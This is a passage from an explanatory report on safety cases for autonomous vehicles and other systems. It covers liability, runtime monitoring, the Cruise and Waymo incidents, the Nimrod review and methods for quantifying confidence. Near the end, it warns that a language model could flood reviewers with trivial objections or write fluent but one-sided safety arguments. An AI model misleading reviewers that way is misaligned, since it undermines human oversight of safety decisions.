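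This arrangement removes much of the pressure to blame the user, but the boundary between machine and human driving remains difficult. Suppose a car signals its user to take over, then crashes while they are still putting down a phone. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed changing the UN rules so that the ADS would keep safe control until the handover was complete. If the user was not ready in time, the ADS would abandon the handover and bring the car to a safer state. This would make it much harder to shift blame to a person who was not yet driving.

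It can also be unclear which company is responsible. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the car, so that a software developer would not have to repeat the whole assessment for each model. It acknowledges in its paper that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be uncertain. If a detector fails because a carmaker mounted the camera too low, each company could blame the other. They would need to agree on the camera's position, and on who checks it, before the first car is sold.

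### Does a safety case protect its author in court?

A good safety case is useful evidence for the defence. In a prosecution under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the defendant must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. A company is better able to prove this if it recorded the hazards it considered, the measures it took and its reasons for rejecting other measures than if it has to reconstruct its reasoning years later.

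The same document can help the other side. In the imaginary taxi fleet, a record that the better sensor would cost 25 times its benefit would help the company show that it had acted reasonably. If the sensor were cheap, the record would show that the company knew of a remedy and refused it. Even the 25-to-1 calculation might worry an American lawyer because of *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a passenger badly burned in a Ford Pinto. The California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages against Ford, which knew from crash tests that the fuel system was vulnerable and had put off inexpensive improvements to save money.

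Fear of liability can make safety cases worse. The partners in the SMIRK project were reluctant to endorse statements that might imply liability. Lawyers may advise engineers to write "performance was acceptable" instead of "the detector missed 12 of 400 cyclists at dusk", although the second statement is much more useful for preventing deaths.

Vague writing protects a company less than it seems to, because test logs and emails would still show what the company knew, and a court might take a missing analysis as a sign of carelessness. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, an authorised company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds required information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

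A new EU product liability directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, has a similar effect on civil claims. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company does not comply with such an order, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a developer cannot rely on withholding a damaging safety case.

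A company also cannot rely on a good safety case to defeat every claim. Under strict product liability, even a careful company may have to compensate someone injured by a defective product. A safety case offers most protection against accusations of negligence or concealment, and only if the company did what it promised in the document. If the taxi company's safety case limited the service to daylight and a manager sent the taxis out at dusk, the document would be the strongest evidence against that manager.

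## How is a safety case kept true after deployment?

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at release, and both will change. In the imaginary taxi fleet, a manager knowingly broke the daylight limit, but the safety case could also have become false without anyone breaking a rule.

Software updates are the most obvious reason a safety case stops being true. Developers who retrain a detector on more pictures of cyclists may make it worse at finding pedestrians, so the old test results may no longer apply. New places also bring new hazards. On freeways, Waymo's software could drive into a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA. Other people's behaviour changes too. If electric bicycles make cyclists at the roundabout faster than the assumed 25 km/h, detecting them 32 metres away is no longer enough, even if the detector works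 as well as before. Some hazards are present from the first day, but nobody thinks of them until someone is hurt.

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

A neural network trained on ordinary streets still gives an answer when it sees something quite different, such as a cyclist carrying a mattress. An out-of-distribution detector looks for such inputs while the car is driving. SMIRK's version relied on reconstructing the image. Another common method uses features, the numbers into which a network converts an image before it gives an answer. The developers calculate the average μ of these features over the training images, and a matrix Σ that describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. A new image with features *z* then lies at a distance *D* from the training images, where

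*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the image's value and the average. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 17 has a *D* of 3.5. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* is above a threshold, which the developers might choose so that only 1% of ordinary images exceed it.

Even at a 1% false alarm rate, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce 18 false alarms a minute. The monitor could wait until an alarm had lasted half a second, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. Most alarms will also be false if unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of these, a million scenes would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The driver behind may hit the car if it brakes hard at every alarm,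 but if it ignores an unfamiliar object, as SMIRK did, it may hit a construction worker. Slowing down a little usually risks less harm than either.

The monitor also misses many errors, because it measures only how unusual an image is, and a network can be wrong about ordinary images. An image of a cyclist in a dark coat may resemble hundreds of training images, yet the network may still fail to detect the cyclist. Familiar objects can also appear in a dangerous sequence that can't be recognized from any single image.

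Engineers can catch some of these errors by comparing the network's output with physical limits, another sensor's readings or the output from a moment earlier. A pedestrian three metres away can't vanish in a tenth of a second, so if the network loses one, the car should act as if the person is still there. This check also raises false alarms, because a pedestrian may have walked behind a parked van. In a simplex architecture, an alarm from either type of monitor could trigger the switch to the simple controller.

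### Safety performance indicators

A run-time monitor protects one car for the next few seconds, but the company needs data from the whole fleet to learn whether the safety case still holds. Crash totals accumulate slowly and rarely show which part of the argument is wrong. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, chosen to test one claim in the safety case. The American standard UL 4600 calls for developers to use SPIs.

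Here is an invented SPI for the roundabout, for a fleet that meets 35,000 cyclists a week there:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects visible cyclists at least 32 metres away, with at most one late detection in 1,000 |
| Measurement | Cyclists first detected closer than 32 metres although nothing hid them, counted weekly |
| Expected count | At most 35 |
| Threshold | 50 |
| Immediate response | Avoid roundabouts in the conditions where the late detections occurred |
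| Repair | Collect more images from those conditions, retrain, and verify again before lifting the restriction |

The threshold is above 35 because weekly counts vary. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the count will reach 50 by chance in about one week in 100. If the rate doubles, the count will almost certainly reach 50 in the first week. At that doubled rate, if one late detection in 1,000 leads to a collision, a company that counted only collisions would wait 14 weeks, on average, for the first.

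A second SPI could record how many cyclists ride faster than 25 km/h. If it crosses its threshold while late detections stay low, the detector is fine but the assumption behind the 32 metres is wrong. The engineers would then have to recalculate the distance, because retraining the network would not correct it.

The first indicator has a serious flaw because it doesn't count cyclists the car never detects. To find them, the company would need people to review a random sample of recordings, or a radar that works independently of the camera. It should also set the threshold and the response in advance, because people can easily explain away a breach afterward as the result of an unusual week.

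### Safety cases that respond to changes

When a safety performance indicator (SPI) or an update shows that something has changed, engineers must find every claim that depended on it. In a safety case of several hundred pages, they usually do this by hand. A dynamic safety case links each item of evidence to the model, spreadsheet or proof it came from, so software can recheck the evidence and mark the affected claims.

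In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) propose a seven-step method for building a safety case that can be rechecked during operation. In the first five steps, engineers plan, write and refine the safety case alongside the design, check the design models, and evaluate the whole argument. In the last two, they connect parts of the argument to live data and recheck those parts while the system is running. A software tool called ACME stores the links and runs the checks.

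The researchers applied the method to an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. One claim is that when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle nearby, its safety software commands the autopilot to slow to 0.1 metres per second. The evidence includes a model of the software's operating modes and a mathematical proof that the software can't get stuck. When the researchers deliberately put an error in the proof, ACME marked the corresponding evidence in the argument as failed.

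Another piece of evidence is a spreadsheet of component failures in the proximity sensor's power supply. The safety-related components together fail 129 times per billion hours, and 8.5 of these failures could violate a safety goal without any safety mechanism catching them. The proportion covered is 1 − 8.5/129, or 93%, which meets the target of 90%. If an engineer replaced the microcontroller with one that lacked error-correcting memory, the uncaught failures would rise from 8.5 to 107.5 per billion hours and the proportion covered would fall to 17%. ACME would report this at the next evaluation, even if the engineer had forgotten that the safety case depended on the spreadsheet.

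But an automatic check covers only what its author wrote into it. One of the published checks confirms that the vehicle enters its cautious mode when an obstacle is closer than a quantity named "StaticObsHorizDist". It doesn't check the value of that quantity, so somebody could cut it to a few centimetres and the check would still pass.

During operation, ACME checks every 50 milliseconds whether the sensor readings are plausible, for example whether an obstacle's reported depth is between 0 and 10 metres. If a reading is out of range, the tool marks that part of the safety case as invalid, and the vehicle can then stop. If a faulty sensor reported an obstacle 40 metres away instead of 4, the reading would pass, because the limit for distance is 50 metres. The readings also came from a simulation, since the vehicle wasn't ready for trials.

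To measure the effort involved, Wei and colleagues asked three engineers to apply the method to this power supply and to the navigation unit of a search-and-rescue robot:

| Minutes needed | By hand | With linked models | With linked models and ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 505 | 262 | 87 |
| Navigation unit | 1,143 | 502 | 105 |

The differences are large, and the engineer working by hand did not attempt the last two steps. However, each column represents one person, so the tool's effect can't be separated from that person's skill. The test also measured how long it took to build a safety case from scratch, not how quickly and reliably engineers can repair the argument after a change, which matters more for a system already in use.

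### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants. The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against her own signal.

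| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk, and the taxi continues to accelerate |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan cross, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
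| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow |
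| 8.8 | It stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but the unforeseen hazard came after the impact. Cruise had designed the taxi to pull over after the kind of collision its software had registered. That minimum risk strategy is reasonable after a scraped door but terrible when a person is under the car. A SACE analysis would have needed to include a hazardous scenario in which the taxi moves after a collision while a person is underneath it. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian through the impacts with the Nissan and then the taxi. But a cyclist who fell in front of the taxi could also have ended up underneath it.

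The taxi had enough information to justify staying where it was. It had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then hit an object it treated as a possible person, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout. No check combined these facts. The wheel-slip monitor limited the harm, since without it the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was moving. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision. This would block traffic, and public anger about stranded Cruise taxis may have led the designers to make the taxi move off quickly.

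SPIs would probably not have exposed the fault before the crash, because such collisions were too rare. The crash alone was enough to show that the strategy was unsafe in every taxi with the same software. At 3:45 the next morning, someone at Cruise wrote in an internal message that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise still kept the fleet running. Its chief executive called the crash an "edge case" and pointed to the company's overall safety record.

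When Cruise met several authorities later that day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that Cruise didn't disclose the dragging, and the law firm's report attributes this partly to a poor internet connection during the video and partly to nobody mentioning the dragging. NHTSA reportedly received the full video, but Cruise didn't show all of it at their meeting or discuss the dragging, and left the dragging out of two written reports. Journalists saw a version that ended at the impact.

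California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise did mention the dragging in its next report to NHTSA, on 2 November, and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. By January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

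The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, so its account may be incomplete, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that it leaves out GM's internal discussions. A dynamic safety case could have shown Cruise which claim had failed, but managers would still have had to decide to withdraw the taxis and tell the regulator why.

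### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began stopping for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a stopped taxi as blocking the bus and moved it. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing the new predictions separately might well have missed the problem.

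Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in passes and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. NHTSA also opened its own investigation in October after outside reports of taxis passing buses.

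Waymo's taxis continued to pass school buses illegally after the correction. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of 19 illegal passes, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those taxis may not have received the correction yet. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The passes had probably become less frequent, but the period included the winter holidays.

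At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a taxi stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A total count of illegal passes would show that the taxis were still breaking the rule. Separate SPIs for the software's decisions and the assistants' answers would also show which needed attention.

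In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. This doesn't prove that the original fault survived, because the later period was much longer and some of its incidents may have had other causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

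Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to stop serving school districts until it had evidence that its correction worked, but Waymo declined because it considered its corrections sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It responded more cautiously to two faults in 2026. When its taxis drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. When it found a fault in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. These measures narrow the operating domain, which can reduce risk before the software is repaired. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways. Days later, the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California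 bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

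## How can one tell whether a safety argument deserves belief?

Waymo considered its school-bus corrections sufficient, but its taxis continued to pass school buses afterwards. A regulator reviewing a safety case must decide whether to believe such claims. Checking the calculations and test reports is not enough, because the most serious flaw may be something the safety case leaves out. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows how badly such a review can go wrong.

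### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. This danger had existed for years, and the safety case should have revealed it.

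The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A careful reader could have found one of the safety case's worst defects by counting the unfinished entries.

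Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". But Haddon-Cave also judged that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared properly. Critics therefore cite the Review as proof that safety cases give false reassurance, while defenders cite it as proof that a good one would have saved 14 lives. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but shorten the documents and rename them "risk cases", to discourage authors from assuming that a system is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

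### Do safety cases encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, argues that the problem extends well beyond one bad document. Her main concern in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), her best-known critique, is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. People writing a safety case start from the claim that the system is safe and look for support. A regulator who reads the finished argument may follow the same reasoning instead of trying to break it. Leveson also objects that teams often write the safety case after the design is complete, when changes are expensive, and treat it as paperwork. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

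In a mailing-list message, Ladkin (*NYTimes*, 2014) asked why the engineers who check compliance in civil aviation don't also suffer from confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in aviation certification and under a safety case regime, and that assessors approach both the same way. That report is one person's experience, and bias is hard to notice in colleagues one respects. But Ladkin's question weakens the claim that safety cases in particular cause the bias, since anyone who wants a certificate has a reason to look for favorable evidence.

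In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases. They reject the premise that teams always write safety cases at the end of development. They acknowledge that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

It is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce accidents. Governments often introduced them after a disaster, together with other reforms, so a later improvement could have several causes. Major accidents are also rare. Suppose an industry had ten fatal accidents in the decade before it adopted safety cases and six in the decade after. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 23% of the time. Individual examples, such as the operator that found missing shutdown valves on its oil platform, show that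 writing a safety case can reveal a danger, but not how often it does or whether another method would have found the same danger for less money.

How far a safety argument can be trusted also depends on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on regulatory culture among the standard criticisms of assurance cases, along with poor guidance on how to write a good argument. A longer document does little to help a regulator who lacks the staff or confidence to challenge a company.

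### Starting from how the system might be unsafe

Hawkins accepts much of the criticism but thinks the remedy is a better process, not a new notation. In his six-stage method, the authors write one level of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, decide how to respond, and make the necessary changes before writing the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the organisation keeps monitoring and updating it during use.

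His example is a pump that delivers insulin. The first draft argues that the pump is safe because the design deals with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The authors then challenge their own draft:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Argue separately that qualified engineers wrote and checked the document |
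| A user may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Require training, a manual and audits |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Argue separately that the search was thorough, and have users report new hazards |
| Patients can be allergic to the pump's materials | Add a fourth hazard to the list and to the argument |

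Some of these responses are about confidence in the argument, not about the pump itself. Hawkins keeps them out of the main argument so that readers can follow how the design controls each hazard. He marks the places that need separate support with assurance claim points, small labels on the GSN diagram that refer to a "confidence argument" elsewhere. A similar label, the operational claim point, refers to what the users must do.

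At the roundabout, for example, the main argument could claim that the detector finds cyclists within 32 metres and cite a test report. An assurance claim point on the link between the claim and the report would lead to reasons for trusting the report, such as evidence that the test cyclists resembled real ones and that nobody had trained the detector on the test images. These reasons don't make the car safer, but the report would be weak evidence without them.

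The method should reduce confirmation bias because the team has to search for objections while it can still change the design. Hawkins also recommends recording defeated challenges so that reviewers can see what the team considered. However, he has demonstrated the method only on this simple example and leaves validation to future work. His confidence arguments also rely heavily on qualifications, reviews and procedures. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser too, so a reviewer needs to ask what the checks found as well as whether they took place.

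### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for the argument itself. They allow only five kinds of step and want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. In most safety cases, the lower claims only make the higher claim more likely. The right-hand column applies the five kinds of step to the invented warehouse robot introduced at the beginning.

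| Step | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a vague claim precise | "The robot is acceptably safe" becomes "The robot does not seriously injure anyone in Warehouse A" |
| Decomposition | Divide a claim into parts | One claim covers collisions and another covers falling loads |
| Calculation | Work out one quantity from others | Speed and braking force give the stopping distance |
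| Evidence incorporation | State what the evidence measured | "The robot stopped in time in all 300 tests" |
| Substitution | Replace a claim with one that is more useful | "It stopped in all the tests" becomes "It stops before touching a person in Warehouse A" |

They later added a sixth kind, for arguments that a claim is false.

Most steps also need a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. The decomposition in the table is valid only if collisions and falling loads are the only ways the robot could seriously injure someone. Once the authors state this condition, they have to support it, and a reviewer can challenge it by naming a third way, such as a battery fire.

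The evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. If *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim, one measure of its weight is

[P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)]

where P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a robot with good brakes would pass a series of tests 99% of the time. If the tests use an empty robot, one with weak brakes might pass 90% of the time, and the weight is only 0.05. With a full load, the weak brakes might pass only 10% of the time, and the weight rises to 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures, but asking how a bad system would perform in the same test is a good way to expose weak evidence.

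### Two attacks on the robot's argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds: rebutting defeaters are reasons a claim may be false, undermining defeaters are reasons to distrust the evidence, and undercutting defeaters are reasons a conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is good.

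Suppose a reviewer points out that all 300 tests used new brakes. This is an undercutting defeater, because the tests might be accurate and the robot might still fail to stop after a year of use. The team repeats the tests with brakes worn to the replacement limit, and the robot stops in time again. The team also adds a side-claim that maintenance staff replace the brakes before they reach that limit, which the warehouse will have to support with its records. The new tests and the side-claim answer the defeater and strengthen the argument.

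The reviewer then asks what happens if someone spills oil. The robot can't stop in time on an oily floor, and the argument assumes that the floor is dry. The team adds a rule that staff must stop the robot as soon as they see a spill, but the rule doesn't cover spills that nobody has noticed. Suppose there is an unnoticed spill on the route for a total of one hour a year, and someone steps into the robot's path once every 1,000 hours. The two would coincide about once in 1,000 years. The team accepts this as a residual doubt and records the estimate, the reason for accepting it and who made the decision.

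Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, would call such a doubt "minor" if it is acceptable alone but could contribute to an unacceptable total. Ten such doubts might be tolerable where 100 would not be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about the world outside the developer's control, and suggests managing some of them by monitoring the system in use. The warehouse could, for instance, count spills and reassess the doubt if spills become more common.

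The search for defeaters needs a stopping point. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers a safety case complete when the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, and no credible new information would change the conclusion. It calls such a conclusion "indefeasible". The first condition is easy to check, but the second depends on what the team considers credible, as the "insane hypothetical" at Cruise showed.

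*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, addresses this weakness with a checklist. At each phase of development, the team considers six possible sources of trouble: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. A checklist makes an omission less likely, but it can't show that nothing is missing. The researchers list handling defeaters and residual doubts among Assurance 2.0's remaining problems.

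### Putting a number on confidence

Doubt about a safety argument can matter more than the risk the argument describes. Suppose a safety case concludes that a car will cause one death per 100 million miles, but the rate could be 20 if the argument is wrong. A reviewer who is 95% confident in the argument should expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 deaths per 100 million miles, more than half of which come from the 5% doubt. Conservative Bayesian inference also depends on the assessor's prior confidence, so a sound way to calculate that confidence would be very useful.

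The obvious way to calculate confidence in a safety argument is to multiply the confidence in each of its steps. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case in which Barrett and colleagues claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), revise the safety case within five more days (81%), and take the system offline within another day (56%). Each percentage is conditional on the success of the earlier steps, so the confidence that all three will happen is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 22%.

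Multiplying every claim in a large safety case gives hopeless results. If the conclusion needs 100 independent claims and each is 99% certain, confidence in the conclusion is 37%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this method and now restrict it to special cases such as the one above. They argue that the right calculation depends on why the argument has several claims. With three claims that are 90%, 85% and 80% certain, the possibilities include:

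| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how the doubts are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each becomes more likely once the earlier ones hold | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average | 85% |
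| Each supports the whole conclusion, but all may share the same weakness | Highest value | at least 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

The same three estimates can therefore justify any figure from 55% to 99.7%. An author who wants a high figure could claim that the doubts are independent, so a reviewer should examine that claim before examining the percentages.

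Bayesian networks can represent more complicated relationships. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows showing what depends on what, then supplies probabilities for each item. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers derive both a program and the procedure for judging its test results from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong, and the program may pass its tests anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33% chance that an incorrect program would pass, but the probabilities printed in their report give about 14%. They explain that they made up the inputs and care more about the relationships than the values, but the discrepancy still shows how easily an error in a network can escape notice if readers don't repeat the calculation.

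Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. After reading a test report, someone might assign 80% to "the brakes are adequate", 10% to "they are inadequate" and 10% to "can't tell". The "belief" that the brakes are adequate is 80%, and its "plausibility", which includes the uncommitted part, is 90%. Suppose a second, independent report leads to 70%, 10% and 20%. Dempster's rule multiplies each percentage from the first report by each from the second, discards the 15% of the total in which the reports contradict each other, and rescales the rest to total 100%. This gives 93% for adequate, 5% for inadequate and 2% uncommitted. Discarding the contradictions is questionable in a safety case, because a reviewer should find out why two reports conflict.

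### Implausible results

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods of calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed a few details to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce.

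Graydon and Holloway examined an argument based on Dempster–Shafer theory for a system with 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost entirely negative, the calculated support for the claim that all hazards were under control fell only from 80% to 77%, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the figure dropped to 8%.

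A method based on Bayesian networks barely responded to a very important doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that it was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method used a questionnaire about whether there were records of the engineers' training and competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high score if their records were complete.

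These examples show that the methods can fail, but they don't show how often. The inventors offered little evidence that the methods work. Only one method was tested in an experiment, with 31 master's students, and its results differed from the students' judgements about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from each other. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, which would check whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether small changes in its layout affect the results, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. The last test would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

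Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Reviewers would reject an argument with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list before calculating anything. The method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so a doubtful hazard list would sharply reduce the final figure. This answers the extreme examples well, but it is less helpful when a claim is 70% certain. Reviewers must then decide whether to treat the claim as true, and the confidence figure was supposed to inform that kind of judgement.

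Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can also give odd results. In one example, testing alone gives 95% confidence in a claim, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the doubts about each are independent, the two together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are independent enough, which leaves 89.5%. Adding the second source of evidence has therefore reduced confidence below the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the calculation treats the claim as unsupported if independence fails, although the tests would still support it.

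For now, numerical estimates of confidence are more useful for finding weak points in a safety argument than for deciding whether to approve a system. An analyst can change one estimate and see whether the conclusion depends on it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and predicts that reviewers will often just address each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) until they judge the remaining confidence "adequate".

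### Language models as authors and critics

Searching for defeaters is slow, and a tired team may stop too early. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined in two case studies whether language models could suggest defeaters, using a small drone's battery as an illustration. The GPT-4 Turbo study had a similar aim. Current models are far more capable, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to their performance.

Software can also check whether an argument is consistent. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies automated logical reasoning to Assurance 2.0 cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a language model can first translate the claims into a form the software can process. Such a check could reveal that one part of the robot's safety case assumes a dry floor while another allows wet cleaning during operation, but it could not reveal that the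 real floor is often wet.

A long list of objections can make the evaluation of a safety argument look more thorough than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls objections that do this "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and notes that authors can manipulate numerical confidence scores to the same effect. A language model could produce hundreds of trivial objections in minutes, and a company could refute them all without addressing the one that matters. *Defeater Cards* therefore recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. The reasons matter most when the team dismisses a defeater, because they help a reviewer check whether the dismissal was justified.

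Using a language model to write the safety case is riskier than using one to criticize it. The model can produce a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, which could worsen the bias that Leveson describes. If the same model then reviews the draft, it may well miss the hazards it left out of the argument.

A convincing test would plant known flaws in realistic safety cases and compare reviewers with and without a model. Suppose reviewers alone find 50 of 100 planted flaws, and a model finds 60. If the reviewers had already found 45 of those 60, the model adds only 15. If it also raises 900 false objections, the reviewers might find more flaws by rereading the cases themselves than by checking the model's objections. The test should therefore measure how many flaws people and the model find together in a fixed number of hours.

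### Safety cases for frontier AI

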